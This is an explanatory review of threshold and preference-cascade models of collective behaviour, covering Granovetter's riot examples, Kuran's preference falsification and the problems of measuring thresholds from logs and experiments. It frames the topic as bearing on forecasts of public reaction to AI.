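# Threshold and preference-cascade models: whether they can be tested and how far they can support AI forecasts

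## How threshold and preference-cascade models work

Threshold models are mathematical models of how a group goes, often suddenly, from inaction to mass action. Sociologists, economists and political scientists use them to study decisions that depend on how many other people have already made the same choice, such as joining a riot, going on strike, adopting a new technology or walking out of a lecture. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person does. In a cascade, each new participant brings the next person to their threshold. Preference-cascade models are closely related, but they also assume that people often hide what they want until enough others have spoken up, so a society can look content shortly before it revolts.

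An early example of these models, according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, is Herbert Simon's 1954 analysis of elections in which some voters like to back the winner and others the underdog. In the 1970s, the game theorist Thomas Schelling generalized the approach and showed that participation in a group can settle at any of several levels. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter asked which of those levels a group would reach if it began with nobody acting, which is a more useful question for predicting sudden change.

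### Granovetter's crowd

Granovetter's main illustration is a riot. Joining gets safer as the riot grows, because each rioter's chance of arrest falls. People differ in how much safety they want and in what they would gain from rioting. A person's threshold is the share of the group that must already be rioting before the benefits of joining exceed the costs for them. Instigators, who will riot alone, have a threshold of 0%, and people who would never join are assigned a threshold of 100%.

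Threshold models can apply even when other people are not the main influence on anyone. Granovetter borrows Max Weber's example of pedestrians putting up umbrellas in a shower. Someone in bad health and wearing a dry-clean-only suit has strong reasons of their own to stay dry, which the model represents as a low threshold. The model stops being interesting only if nearly everyone has a threshold of 0% or 100%, because then hardly anyone is responding to anyone else.

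What decides the outcome is the threshold distribution, the way thresholds vary across the population. Write F(x) for the share of people whose threshold is x or lower (statisticians call F the cumulative distribution function). Suppose 60% of a crowd is rioting now. A moment later the rioters will be exactly those people whose thresholds are 60% or lower, a share of F(60%). If r(t) is the share rioting at time t, the rule is therefore

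r(t+1) = F(r(t)).

The riot stops growing when another round brings in nobody new, which happens when F(r) = r. On a graph, r starts at zero and rises until it reaches the first point where the curve F meets the 45-degree diagonal.

Granovetter then imagines 100 people in a square, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The instigator, whose threshold is 0, breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If a second person with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody joins because everyone else needs at least two people to be rioting already. A newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

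*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) shows that a cascade reaches everyone in a group of N people only if, for every number L from 0 to N − 1, more than L people have a threshold of L or lower. Otherwise, it stops at the lowest L where this condition fails. A group's average threshold is therefore a poor guide to what the group will do. In the paper's most telling example, everybody has a threshold of one, far below the average of 49.5 in Granovetter's crowd, yet nobody acts because nobody has a threshold of zero.

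Granovetter's second example shows that such results don't depend on a perfectly even spread of thresholds. He gives 100 people thresholds that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 25, and varies only the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds differ. As the standard deviation increases from zero, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six. At a standard deviation of roughly 12.2, it jumps to nearly 100. With still more variation, it falls towards 50.

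The jump is easy to reproduce by applying the rule repeatedly. With a standard deviation of 12, about 2% of the crowd will riot unprompted, and the riot settles at about 4%. With a standard deviation of 13, nearly 3% will riot unprompted, and the successive shares are roughly 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10, 12, 16, 23, 45, 94 and 100%. For eight rounds the second riot looks like a slightly larger version of the first, but four rounds later it includes the whole crowd. Geometrically, the low resting point disappears once the curve F no longer touches the diagonal near its left-hand end. Granovetter admits that there is no obvious sociological explanation for this.

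Whether a riot spreads also depends on who happens to be in the crowd. Suppose a city's population has thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 99%, and crowds of 100 form at random. Granovetter calculates that 37% of these crowds will contain no instigator, and another 14% will contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1%. So in about half of the crowds, at most one person riots, although all the crowds come from the same population. Two cities could therefore have very different histories of rioting even if a survey would show no difference between them.

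These examples explain why collective behaviour surprises people. They also show why it is hard to predict, because a forecaster needs to know the thresholds of the few people at the bottom of the distribution almost exactly. Small errors matter much less for some distributions than for others, and Granovetter stresses that a resting point can be robust. But a forecaster can't tell which kind of distribution they are dealing with unless they already know a good deal about it.

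### Kuran's addition: what people want and what they show

A threshold describes only behaviour. Granovetter illustrates this with the sociologist David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys. Most of the boys did not think stealing cars was right, or even much want to do it, but none could admit this to the others without losing face. Their thresholds for joining in were therefore low, and an observer who knew only those thresholds could not tell that most of the boys would have preferred not to steal.

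The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, built the gap between private and public preferences into the model. A person's private preference is the position they would take in a secret ballot, and their public preference is the one they display to others. Preference falsification occurs when the two differ because of perceived social pressure. Sunstein (2025), in *When People Don't Say What They Think*, gives an example from Washington. A friend of his asked a senator she knew why he had voted against confirming her for a government post. He replied that more people had supported her than had voted for her.

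In Kuran's model a government and an opposition compete for public support. Place the government's programme at 0 and the opposition's at 1, and let x be a person's private preference and y their public one, both between 0 and 1. The person chooses y to make the following sum as large as possible:

R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|).

R is reputation, meaning the rewards and punishments that come with being on a given side. It rises with the share of people on that side, because supporters give one another company and a sense of importance, and a strong party can do more for them. N is integrity, which shrinks as the person's public position moves away from their private one. The sum leaves out the person's hopes for the country because one voice has almost no effect on who governs. Kuran therefore assumes that people treat the political outcome as given and consider what they personally stand to lose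 by speaking or keeping quiet.

This trade-off gives each person a threshold. *Optimal (Non-)Repression Under Preference Falsification* (Ho, 2020) uses a simpler version, in which the reputational reward for backing a side equals its expected share of support, and δ is what a person loses by completely misrepresenting their view. Let S be the opposition's expected share, and suppose everyone backs one side or the other, so the government's share is 1 − S. Someone who privately favours the opposition gets S by saying so and 1 − S − δ by pretending to support the government, so they speak up once S exceeds (1 − δ)/2. A sincere government supporter publicly backs the opposition once S exceeds (1 + δ)/2. If δ is 0.6, the thresholds are 20% and 80%. If δ is 1 or more, the private opponent speaks up even when entirely alone, so instigators are people who lose a lot by pretending.

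The integrity term keeps people from all switching sides at once. Kuran contrasts his account with an earlier one by the economist Gordon Tullock, in which people care only about rewards and so switch as soon as the other side offers more. In Iran in 1978 and 1979, the Shah's supporters deserted him gradually, and some held out at great risk after he had fallen. On Kuran's account, those who liked the Shah most held out longest because they would have lost the most integrity by pretending to oppose him.

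The mathematics is much like Granovetter's, except that people respond to the share of support they expect the opposition to have, which can change before anyone has acted. The people who find it worthwhile to side with the opposition at that expected share make up its actual share. If the two differ, people revise their expectations until the expected and actual shares match. (Kuran weights people by influence, so a lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote district.) In one of Kuran's cases, the opposition's share has equilibria at 0, 20% and 100%, but the one at 20% is unstable. As long as people expect a share below 20%, support falls back to zero. If a revelation about how many people are hiding their views persuades them that the share is above 20%, support rises to 100%.

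In this model, that climb starts only when people's expectations or the rewards of taking sides change, for instance when a government relaxes its repression. Private discontent can make a society easier to tip, but it isn't enough by itself. In another of Kuran's cases, a fifth of the population privately supports the opposition completely, yet nobody says so because nobody expects others to join them.

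*Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991), a paper on the East European revolutions of 1989, illustrates the mechanism with ten people. Each person openly opposes the government once the percentage of the population already doing so reaches their threshold. The thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The first person opposes the government regardless, so open opposition stands at 10%. It stays there because the next two people need to see 20%. If the second person's threshold falls from 20 to 10, they join and raise open opposition to 20%. That is enough for the third person, who raises it to 30%, and so on until nine of the ten are in open opposition, all but the person with a threshold of 100. The effect depends on the neighbouring thresholds. If the third person's threshold had been 30, the same change in the second person would have raised open opposition only from 10% to 20%.

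This is a preference cascade, in which people stop falsifying their preferences because others have stopped. The arithmetic is the same as in the crowd of 100, with the added claim that many of those who join late had wanted change all along. Kuran used that claim to explain why revolutions surprise even their leaders and afterwards seem inevitable. The nine who end up in opposition did not necessarily all want the government gone. With δ at 0.6, Ho's sincere loyalists also change sides once the opposition passes 80%, and from then on they are the ones pretending. Kuran thinks new revolutionary governments have good reason to suspect some of their own supporters. Public opinion is therefore unreliable evidence of private opinion both before and after a landslide.

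### Two neighbouring ideas

Pluralistic ignorance is a shared mistake about what other people think or do. Floyd Allport described the phenomenon in 1924, and Richard Schanck named it a few years later. It often accompanies preference falsification, since people who hide their views mislead one another, but each can occur without the other. Preference falsification occurs alone when everyone in a dictatorship knows that everyone else hates the dictator but keeps quiet for fear of the police. Conversely, neighbours who never discuss politics may be wrong about each other's views even though none of them has concealed anything. Publishing an honest opinion poll would correct pluralistic ignorance, but it would do little for people who already know what others think and fear punishment.

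In an information cascade (economists usually write "informational"), people decide one after another and treat earlier choices as evidence about which option is better. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch set out the theory in 1992. Ho describes how Susanne Lohmann applied similar reasoning to protest: moderate, poorly informed citizens learn something about how bad the government is from a large turnout, and some of them join as a result. These people have changed their minds, whereas the late joiners in a preference cascade have only changed what they are willing to show.

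Secret ballots held just before and just after the event would distinguish a preference cascade from an information cascade. The two ballots would give the same result in a pure preference cascade, whereas in an information cascade private opinion would have changed between them. Real episodes probably mix the two, and both look the same in public, with a few people acting first and many following.

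### What the models take for granted

The assumptions behind these models matter for forecasting public reaction to AI. If they hold, a population that seldom voices concern about AI could start voicing it loudly and with little warning. If they fail, the present quiet may mean that most people are not very worried, and a forecast of sudden alarm needs other support.

Threshold models assume that thresholds can be known. Granovetter concedes that they are hard to measure before people act, and suggests inferring them from the order in which people acted. A common way to do this is to count how many of a person's contacts had already acted when that person did, a measure called exposure at adoption. The main experimental alternative is the strategy method, in which researchers ask each participant for a decision at every possible level of participation by others.

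Knowing people's thresholds helps only if those thresholds stay stable. Granovetter claims that in many situations they stay stable long enough for the group to reach equilibrium, not that each person has a fixed riot threshold for life. A threshold depends on the costs and benefits of a particular situation. The arrival of a large police force, for example, may change the threshold of everyone present, raising it for most and perhaps lowering it for a few who enjoy confrontation.

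The models also assume that people are more likely to join when they expect more others to join. Economists call such decisions strategic complements, and call them strategic substitutes when expecting more participants makes a person less likely to join. Ho notes that researchers have modelled protest both ways, because a bigger protest is more likely to succeed but also gives a sympathiser a better excuse to stay at home. Granovetter allows a person's net benefit from joining to rise and fall as the crowd grows, provided that once it turns positive it never turns negative again. His counterexample is a stranger in town who avoids an empty restaurant as a bad sign and a packed one because of the wait. If enough people behave like that, the size of the crowd may never settle.

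The basic model assumes global visibility, meaning that everyone can see how many people have joined. Under local visibility, people see only what their own contacts do. Granovetter knew that the assumption of global visibility was often wrong. The Watts riot of 1965 in Los Angeles consisted of more than 1,850 separate incidents over five days and a wide area, and no participant could have kept count. People may also be influenced more by friends than by strangers. In a crowd of 100 where 48 are rioting, someone with a threshold of 50% stays out if they weigh everyone equally. But if they know 20 people in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and give friends twice the weight of strangers, they perceive 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and join.

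Kuran's version also requires that the hidden preferences existed before the event. He treats private preferences as given when working out what people will say in public, although he allows that leaders and economic change can reshape them over time. If people formed their views during the event, the cascade did not reveal hidden preferences, and persuasion or learning has to be the explanation. To find hidden views in advance, researchers need ways of asking that protect the person answering. One is the list experiment, in which people report only how many items on a list apply to them, without revealing their answer to any sensitive item.

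## Why thresholds cannot be read off from who acted when

Researchers in sociology, economics, medicine and computer science often take a person's threshold to be the number of their contacts who had already acted when that person did. Berry, Cameron and colleagues (2018) show in *The Opacity Problem in Social Contagion* that this exposure-at-adoption rule gets many thresholds wrong, even with a complete log of who knew whom, who acted and when.

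### What a log pins down

People check what others are doing only now and then. Suppose a student looks at her phone on Monday, sees that two friends have joined a protest group, and does nothing. She looks again on Thursday, when five have joined, and joins too. Her threshold is three, four or five, but we can't tell which from the log, because she never faced the choice with three or four friends in the group.

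If a person held back at exposure a and acted at exposure b, their threshold is greater than a and no greater than b. The log gives the exact threshold only when b = a + 1. The exposure-at-adoption rule sets the threshold at b, the top of the interval, so any error is an overestimate. Many data sets don't contain a, because they record when people acted but not when they looked and did nothing.

For people who never acted, the interval has no upper bound. A student who stayed at home when six of her ten friends were marching might have gone if a seventh had, or might never have gone. Tanase, Algesheimer and Mariani (2024), in *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions*, add that people often act some time after reaching their threshold, by which time more of their friends may have acted.

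Berry and colleagues use a three-person example to show that better record-keeping would not always help. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal all know one another. Ana has a threshold of 0, and Ben and Cal each have a threshold of 1. Ana has to act first. Ben and Cal are then both ready to act. If Ben acts next, Cal has two active friends when he acts, so the rule gives him a threshold of 2. If Cal acts next, the same happens to Ben. Barring an exact tie, these are the only possible orders, and in each the rule overstates someone's threshold.

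The error can be much larger in a crowd. Suppose 100 people can all see one another and act one at a time. One has a threshold of 0 and the other 99 have a threshold of 1. If we record how many people had already acted when each person joined, we get 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, which is the list of thresholds in Granovetter's imaginary square. Any 100 people who all join a riot one at a time produce the same list, whatever their thresholds. A researcher who treated these counts as thresholds would conclude that the riot depended on one particular person at every step, when anyone except the instigator could have gone home without stopping it.

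Having people act in simultaneous rounds doesn't help much. In the bell-curve crowd with a standard deviation of 13, the riot grew from 23% to 45% to 94% in successive rounds. About half the crowd joined in the step from 45% to 94%, having held back at 23%. The rule assigns all of them a threshold of 45%, but their true thresholds average about 32%.

### How often it goes wrong

To see how common the problem is, Berry and colleagues checked every connected network of two, three or four people, with every assignment of thresholds that lets the behaviour reach everyone. In 86 of the 115 combinations (75%), at least one person's threshold always remained uncertain.

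Thresholds were harder to recover in larger simulated networks. When 1,000 people had 12 contacts each on average, about 721 acted, and the log was enough to determine the thresholds of 113. With 20 contacts each, 983 acted, and only 13 thresholds could be determined. People with many contacts are likely to find that several have acted since they last looked, which leaves a range of possible thresholds. In another simulation, everyone except a few starters had a threshold of 20% of their contacts. The thresholds estimated by the exposure-at-adoption rule were instead spread roughly evenly, and about one person in ten seemed to need all of their contacts to act first.

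The researchers then followed 50 hashtags among 3.2 million Twitter users. They counted two users as connected if each had mentioned the other, and assumed that users checked their contacts' activity whenever they posted. Among users who adopted a hashtag after at least one contact had, 21% of adoptions had an uncertain threshold. The share was 9% for those who adopted after one contact and 34% for those who adopted after two.

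That 21% may well be too low. Using follower links would have made the network denser, and uncertainty grows with density. The method also counts a threshold as exact if the latest change in a user's exposure was a single contact, even if the user then posted several times before using the hashtag. In a strict threshold model, that user should have used it in the first of those posts.

Uncertainty about a fifth of adoptions was enough to change the conclusions. For each hashtag, Berry and colleagues calculated how likely people were to adopt it after one contact had, after two, and so on, once using the top of every interval and once using the bottom. With the top, the chance of adoption rose between the first contact and the second for nearly every hashtag, which suggests that people respond to reinforcement from several friends. With the bottom, it fell for 19 of the 50, which suggests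 that the first friend had most of the influence. The 19 include #ferguson and #kony2012, two of the political surges of most interest to students of cascades. For the other 31, including #bringbackourgirls and #trayvonmartin, the chance rose whichever end they used.

Berry and colleagues also propose a correction that estimates thresholds from personal characteristics. They fit a regression to only the people whose thresholds can be determined exactly from the log, then use it to estimate everyone else's. They tested this on simulated people whose thresholds depended on one known trait plus random noise. The exposure-at-adoption rule's typical error was 3.1 to 8.1 times the error that the noise made unavoidable, depending on the network. The regression reduced this to about 1.15 to 1.35 times, although fewer than 15% of the thresholds could be determined exactly.

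This is a large improvement, but the conditions were very favourable. The trait accounted for about 90% of the variation in thresholds, and the regression had the same form as the equation that generated them. Researchers seldom know which traits matter, and even more rarely have measured one that matters this much. The people whose thresholds are known exactly also tend to have acted when few of their contacts had, so the repair works only if traits and thresholds are related in the same way among people who acted late or never acted.

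### When friends would have acted anyway

The argument so far has relied on an assumption that Berry and colleagues make throughout, that people acted because their friends did. A log of who acted when can't establish this. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) illustrate the problem in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* with two friends, Ian and Joey, who jump off a bridge. Ian might jump after Joey because Joey inspired him. Or they might have become friends through a shared love of roller coasters, and the taste for danger behind it might also lead each of them to jump. Or they might both be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when it was breaking apart and jumping was safer than staying. In all three cases, the log would show Joey jumping and then Ian.

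Homophily is the tendency of similar people to become friends. Shalizi and Thomas prove that when the similarity lies in an unmeasured trait, observation alone cannot separate the effects of homophily from those of influence, at least without strong assumptions about the form the effects take. Joey's jump is evidence that he likes danger. Because friends resemble each other, it is also evidence that Ian likes danger, so it predicts that Ian will jump even if he never hears about Joey's jump. Adjusting for Ian's past behaviour doesn't remove this link, and adjusting for his recorded traits removes it only if they capture everything about his taste for danger that affects either whom he befriends or whether he jumps.

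Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler, who argued that obesity spreads between friends, used one-sided friendships to separate influence from other causes of similarity. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mostly from Joey to Ian, whereas a new fast-food restaurant would affect both alike. Shalizi and Thomas tested this idea on 5,000 simulated networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody. In about 77% of them, the estimated effect of the named friend on the namer was still larger than the reverse, which was the pattern supposed to reveal influence.

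Shared events cause a similar problem. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) says that homophily and shared environments are both nearly ubiquitous in social networks, and that researchers generally can't control for every source of homophily without very rich and expensive data.

Even a narrow interval for a person's threshold may be wrong. Suppose a woman ignores a petition when none of her friends has signed it. A scandal breaks, one friend signs, and an hour later she signs too. By Berry and colleagues' test, her threshold is exactly one. But if the scandal alone would have led her to sign, her threshold had already fallen to zero.

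The classic dispute over influence and shared events concerns how doctors took up the antibiotic tetracycline after its launch in November 1953. James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied 125 doctors in four Illinois cities, and their book, *Medical Innovation*, became a standard example of a new practice spreading through a professional network. Burt (1987) reanalysed the data in *Social Contagion and Innovation* and concluded that contagion was not the main reason the drug spread. Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) pointed out in *Medical Innovation Revisited* that earlier analyses had left out advertising. Lederle, the first company to sell the drug, had budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year.

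Van den Bulte and Lilien used four measures of each doctor's exposure to colleagues who had already prescribed the drug. When they ignored advertising, all four measures were associated with adoption, though one only weakly. The odds of adopting were two to three times as high for a doctor with the highest possible exposure as for a doctor with none. When they accounted for the volume of advertising in three medical journals, none of the four associations was statistically significant.

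This shows how easily an omitted cause can be mistaken for influence, but it doesn't show that the doctors ignored one another. The advertising figure is the same for every doctor in a given month, and Lederle's advertising rose closely in step with the number of adopters, so their effects can barely be separated statistically. Van den Bulte and Lilien concede that their model could have missed a modest effect of colleagues. A later analysis of the same data, which gave each city and month its own baseline, found that their advertising result was misleading and that the doctors' networks had a significant effect. *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente, 2011) also found contagion for another new product after controlling for marketing. Although the tetracycline records are among the most closely studied in the field, it is still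 unclear whether the doctors influenced one another.

### One growth curve, several explanations

For many protests, researchers have only a series of crowd sizes, with no record of individuals. *Individual Thresholds and Social Diffusion* (Braun, 1995) shows that simple threshold distributions correspond to well-known hypotheses about how behaviour spreads, and illustrates the approach with the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig in autumn 1989. This correspondence makes threshold models easy to fit, but it also makes a good fit weak evidence for thresholds.

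In one town, people pay no attention to one another, and each day a tenth of those who haven't yet joined a movement decide to join. In a second town, 10% of people are instigators, and the thresholds of the other 90% are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. In both towns, if a share r has joined by one day, a share F(r) = 0.1 + 0.9r will have joined by the next. Both movements therefore reach 10% of the town on the first day, 19% on the second, 27% on the third and 34% on the fourth. If the police had arrested the second town's instigators the night before the first day, nobody else there would have joined, whereas arresting the people about to join in the first town would not have changed anyone else's decision.

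Growth in both towns is fastest on the first day. An S-shaped curve, with a slow start and then a surge, looks more like a cascade, but it can also appear when people don't influence each other. Van den Bulte and Lilien give the example of a product whose price falls steadily while the amounts people are willing to pay follow a bell curve. A steadily worsening grievance could produce the same curve in a protest.

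The detailed shape of the adoption curve can sometimes help distinguish threshold models from other models. *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (Young 2007) compares them with simple contagion, in which people adopt after meeting someone who has adopted or hearing about the innovation from outside. Adoption by simple contagion cannot speed up once half the population has adopted, however much people differ in how quickly they catch on, but adoption in a threshold model can. If people instead wait for evidence that the innovation works, adoption must slow down at first, however their doubts are distributed.

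A movement that was still accelerating after 60% of its potential members had joined would therefore count against simple contagion. But to use this test on a protest, a researcher would have to know how many people might ever join, to tell when half of them have. Young also plots two S-curves that look almost the same, one from simple contagion and one that simple contagion could never produce. Estimates of crowd size are unlikely to be good enough to tell them apart. Young assumes that people meet at random, and says that the method is no substitute for data on individuals.

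### What records can still establish

If people were responding to one another, a log does put limits on the threshold distribution. The share of people with thresholds of x or lower is at least the share whose intervals end at or below x, and at most the share whose intervals begin below x. In the bell-curve crowd, these limits are 45% and 94% for thresholds of 30% or lower, and the true figure is 65%. That range is too wide to forecast the next riot, but it rules out the claim that only a small minority would join a riot involving 30% of the crowd. By the same reasoning, Berry and colleagues' evidence for reinforcement is much better for the 31 hashtags where both ends of the intervals agree than for the 19 where they don't.

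Imperfect thresholds may also be good enough for prediction. Granovetter describes a test by David Dozier, who used data on when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier inferred thresholds from the order of adoption in 18 villages, related them to the women's characteristics, and used the results to predict adoption in the other five. The threshold model did worse than conventional methods when the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, but far better when they explained more than half, with many predictions almost perfectly accurate. Granovetter advises caution because some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the period Dozier was predicting. Still, a rule that overstates thresholds similarly in every village could be useful for forecasting adoption in the next one.

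Records become far more informative when researchers control what people are exposed to. Lee, Lazer and Riedl's *Complex Contagion in Social Networks* (2025) reports a country-scale field experiment that randomly assigned people to have either one or two friends whom the researchers had encouraged to share a coupon for mobile data. Because the assignment was random, hidden similarities between friends can't explain a difference between the two groups. According to the Network Science Institute's *NetSI team awarded the 2026 James S. Coleman Award for Outstanding Article*, the study found evidence of complex contagion, in which people are more likely to adopt something when several contacts reinforce it.

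Forecasting a movement that hasn't started is harder. Everyone who has kept quiet has a threshold above the level of participation they have seen, but the records put no upper limit on that threshold. Tanase and colleagues therefore estimate thresholds from the choices people make in experiments.

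## Measuring thresholds by experiment, and whether they stay fixed

We could have asked the student with the phone beforehand whether she would join the protest group if three of her friends were in it, if four were, and if five were. Her threshold would be the lowest number at which she said yes, which we couldn't have worked out from a log. This way of asking is called the strategy method, and the economist Reinhard Selten proposed it in 1967.

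The method also deals with homophily and shared events, because the researchers choose how many others have acted. If someone says no when two others have acted and yes when three have, only the number has changed between the two answers. The method also works for people who have never acted and for products that nobody can buy yet.

### What the answers are worth

Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues gave participants a reason to answer honestly by paying them according to their answers (*What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, 2025, revised 2026). They told participants that each would later join a group with four others, and that the number of those four who adopted a product would decide which of the participant's answers took effect. Participants didn't know that number when they answered and couldn't change it, so a false answer could lose them money but never gain them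 any.

It is less certain that people know how they will behave. Lazzaro and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which people made much the same choices in advance as they did on the spot. Klein and O'Brien (2023), in *Threshold Violations in Social Judgment*, found otherwise in ten preregistered experiments with 5,542 people. Participants decided how many good or bad acts would lead them to reward or punish someone, and then watched the acts happen. Depending on the details, people who had settled on three acts could be led to respond after two or wait for a fourth. Klein and O'Brien argue that people set a threshold by making one summary judgement about many possible courses of events, but then apply it to a single course of events, which may be more or less persuasive than they had allowed for. Judging a person is different from joining a protest, but people deciding whether to join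 one also respond to particular events and people.

The other assumption is that people respond to numbers in the same way whether the stakes are low or high. Paying participants makes them take a lottery seriously, but it can't reproduce the risk of losing a job or a friend. Lazzaro and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to behaviour that is public, morally charged or part of someone's identity.

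### Seven lotteries

Each "product" in their experiment was an urn of 40 balls. A participant who adopted it drew one ball, which was worth 300 points if it was blue and nothing if it was orange. A participant who declined got 100 points for certain. In the attractive urns 90% of the visible balls were blue, and in the unattractive ones 50% were. The researchers hid the colours of a quarter, half or all of the balls in some urns and left every ball visible in others. Attractive and unattractive urns look the same when every ball is hidden, so there were seven distinct products. For each product, 399 participants said whether they would adopt it if 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of their four peers had.

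The response patterns fitted a threshold in 92.9% of cases, meaning that the person never switched from yes back to no as the number of adopters rose. Only six of the 32 possible ways to answer five yes-or-no questions have this property, so random answers would fit about 19% of the time. The result is weaker support for threshold models than it looks, because it includes people who ignored their peers and always said yes or always said no. Participants also saw the five situations in increasing order, and Lazzaro and colleagues acknowledge that the method may encourage tidy answers. Their main statistical analysis covers only the 326 of 399 people whose answers fitted a threshold for every product.

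The thresholds depended heavily on the product. When all the balls in an attractive urn were visible, people who were willing to adopt needed an average of 0.30 of their four peers to adopt first. The average was 1.83 for an unattractive urn with all its balls visible. Hiding half the balls in an attractive urn raised the average to 1.59. The proportion of people whose decision depended on their peers rose from 14.0% to 57.6% when half the balls were hidden.

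It makes sense to rely on others when the odds are unclear, because they may know something. The effect of attractiveness is more surprising, because when 20 blue and 20 orange balls are in plain view, nobody can learn anything about the odds from what others choose. Lazzaro and colleagues suggest that people may have been close to indifferent, unsure how much they liked the gamble, or inclined to conform. Being asked the same question five times, with only the number of peers changing, may also have led some participants to think that the number ought to matter.

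The researchers also had 101 people choose without hearing anything about their peers. For nearly every product, these people adopted more often than the main group did when told that none of their peers had adopted. Evidently, some people who would act on their own hold back when they hear that nobody else has acted. A researcher who counted everyone who acts in isolation as an instigator would therefore count too many.

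Among people willing to adopt, the product's features and five measured traits (age, education, gender, risk aversion and optimism about the draw) together explained 34.9% of the variation in thresholds. The published coefficients imply that the traits contributed only about 2 points of this. Allowing each person a general tendency towards high or low thresholds raised the total to 60.3%. So roughly a third of the variation came from the product and a quarter from lasting differences between people that the measured traits didn't capture. The remaining 40% was either noise or individual people's reactions to particular products.

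Five plausible traits accounted for almost none of the variation in thresholds here, which weakens the case for Berry and colleagues' proposal to estimate thresholds from personal characteristics. They tested the proposal on simulated people with one highly predictive trait.

Differences between products can also determine whether adoption spreads. Lazzaro and colleagues simulated adoption in the real social networks of 75 Indian villages, assigning their participants' thresholds to villagers at random and starting each simulation with two connected adopters. An attractive urn with every ball visible reached about 92% of a village on average, but an urn with every ball hidden reached only 16%. The thresholds came from the same 399 people in both cases.

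Every participant had exactly four peers, so someone who waited for two of them may have needed two people to act first, or half the group. In a crowd of 1,000, that person might join after two people or after 500.

### Energy policies, messaging apps and affirmative action

Tanase and colleagues estimate thresholds without asking about every level. They assume that a person weighs a product's own merits against what they have now, and adds something for each friend who has adopted it. The person's threshold is then

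threshold = resistance ÷ weight of the social signal.

Resistance is how much more a person would value the status quo than adopting if none of their friends had adopted. The weight is how much more adopting would be worth to them if all their friends had adopted than if none had. If someone's resistance to a new app is 3 and the weight is 5, they adopt once 60% of their friends have. Someone with negative resistance adopts whatever their friends do, and someone whose resistance exceeds the weight never adopts.

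To estimate these quantities, the researchers had 296 Americans choose repeatedly between carbon-capture policies, and 300 other people choose between messaging apps. Each choice offered three alternatives and the option of none. The alternatives differed in features such as cost or video calling, and in the percentage of the participant's friends who supposedly supported or used them. The researchers then fitted their model to all but one of each person's choices and used it to predict the remaining one. The predictions were right 68% of the time for policies and 77% for apps, compared with 25% for random guessing. The 68% is respectable given that only 77% of people gave the same answer both times when the policy study repeated one choice.

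It is less impressive as a test of thresholds. Friends' support accounted for only 15% of the weight people gave to a policy's features, less than the starting date or the cost, so a model could predict most choices well and still get the thresholds wrong. The evidence is better for apps, where friends accounted for 57%. Tanase and colleagues also checked that their estimated thresholds predicted choices better than random thresholds did, but that is a weak test. The policy study estimated 16 quantities for each person from 15 choices, which was possible only because the statistical method pulls everyone's estimates towards the group average. The method also assumes that everyone has a threshold, so unlike the strategy method, it can't identify people who don't have one.

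The two studies found very different levels of social influence. For apps, 61% of the combinations of person and product had a threshold that friends' choices could reach. For energy policies, only 20% did, and in the rest the person would support or reject the policy whatever their friends thought. All of these choices were hypothetical, but Tanase and colleagues cite earlier research in which hypothetical choices matched real behaviour very closely, at least in some settings.

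At least some political opinions depend on how many other people share them. In *Eliciting Thresholds for Interdependent Behavior*, Janas, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2024) measured thresholds for supporting affirmative action among more than 5,000 Asian, Black, Hispanic and White adults in the United States. In every group, most men and women made their support depend on how many others supported the policy. Thresholds varied widely and were related to how much people expected to benefit from the policy and how much pressure they felt to conform.

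According to the preregistration, *Eliciting thresholds for collective behavior* (2023), the researchers would donate on each participant's behalf to an organisation that either supported or opposed affirmative action. Half the participants started with a default that favoured affirmative action and half with one that opposed it. They then stated how many others would have to act before they would switch from one decision to the other. They answered once about a representative sample of Americans and once about people more like themselves, such as people of the same race or gender. For 80% of participants, choosing the recipient themselves would put their email address on a public website. The other 20% chose anonymously.

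Having one's address published is a mild form of the reputational harm in Kuran's model, so this experiment is the closest of the three to speaking out on a contested issue. But the researchers asked people directly for a switching point, so they too assumed that everyone has one. This difference in method may partly explain why the results differ from those on energy policy, where few people seemed to care what their friends thought.

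### Three ways for a threshold to move

Critics of threshold models often object that thresholds aren't fixed. They can mean that a person has different thresholds for different issues, that outside events change them, or that the cascade itself changes them, and some of these objections are more damaging than others.

Granovetter's model allows a person's threshold to differ between issues, so these differences are mostly an inconvenience. In the lottery experiment, the same person's thresholds for two different urns had a correlation of only about 0.39 after controlling for the products and the measured traits. Those gambles were nearly identical and took place in a single sitting, so the correlation between thresholds for a gamble and a demonstration is presumably weaker. Forecasters therefore have to measure the threshold distribution for the issue they care about instead of borrowing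 one from another issue.

Outside events are a bigger problem because they limit how long a measurement stays accurate. Janas and colleagues found that thresholds for supporting affirmative action shifted after federal support for it changed. People's beliefs and the benefits they perceived stayed the same, so a researcher tracking only those would have missed the shift.

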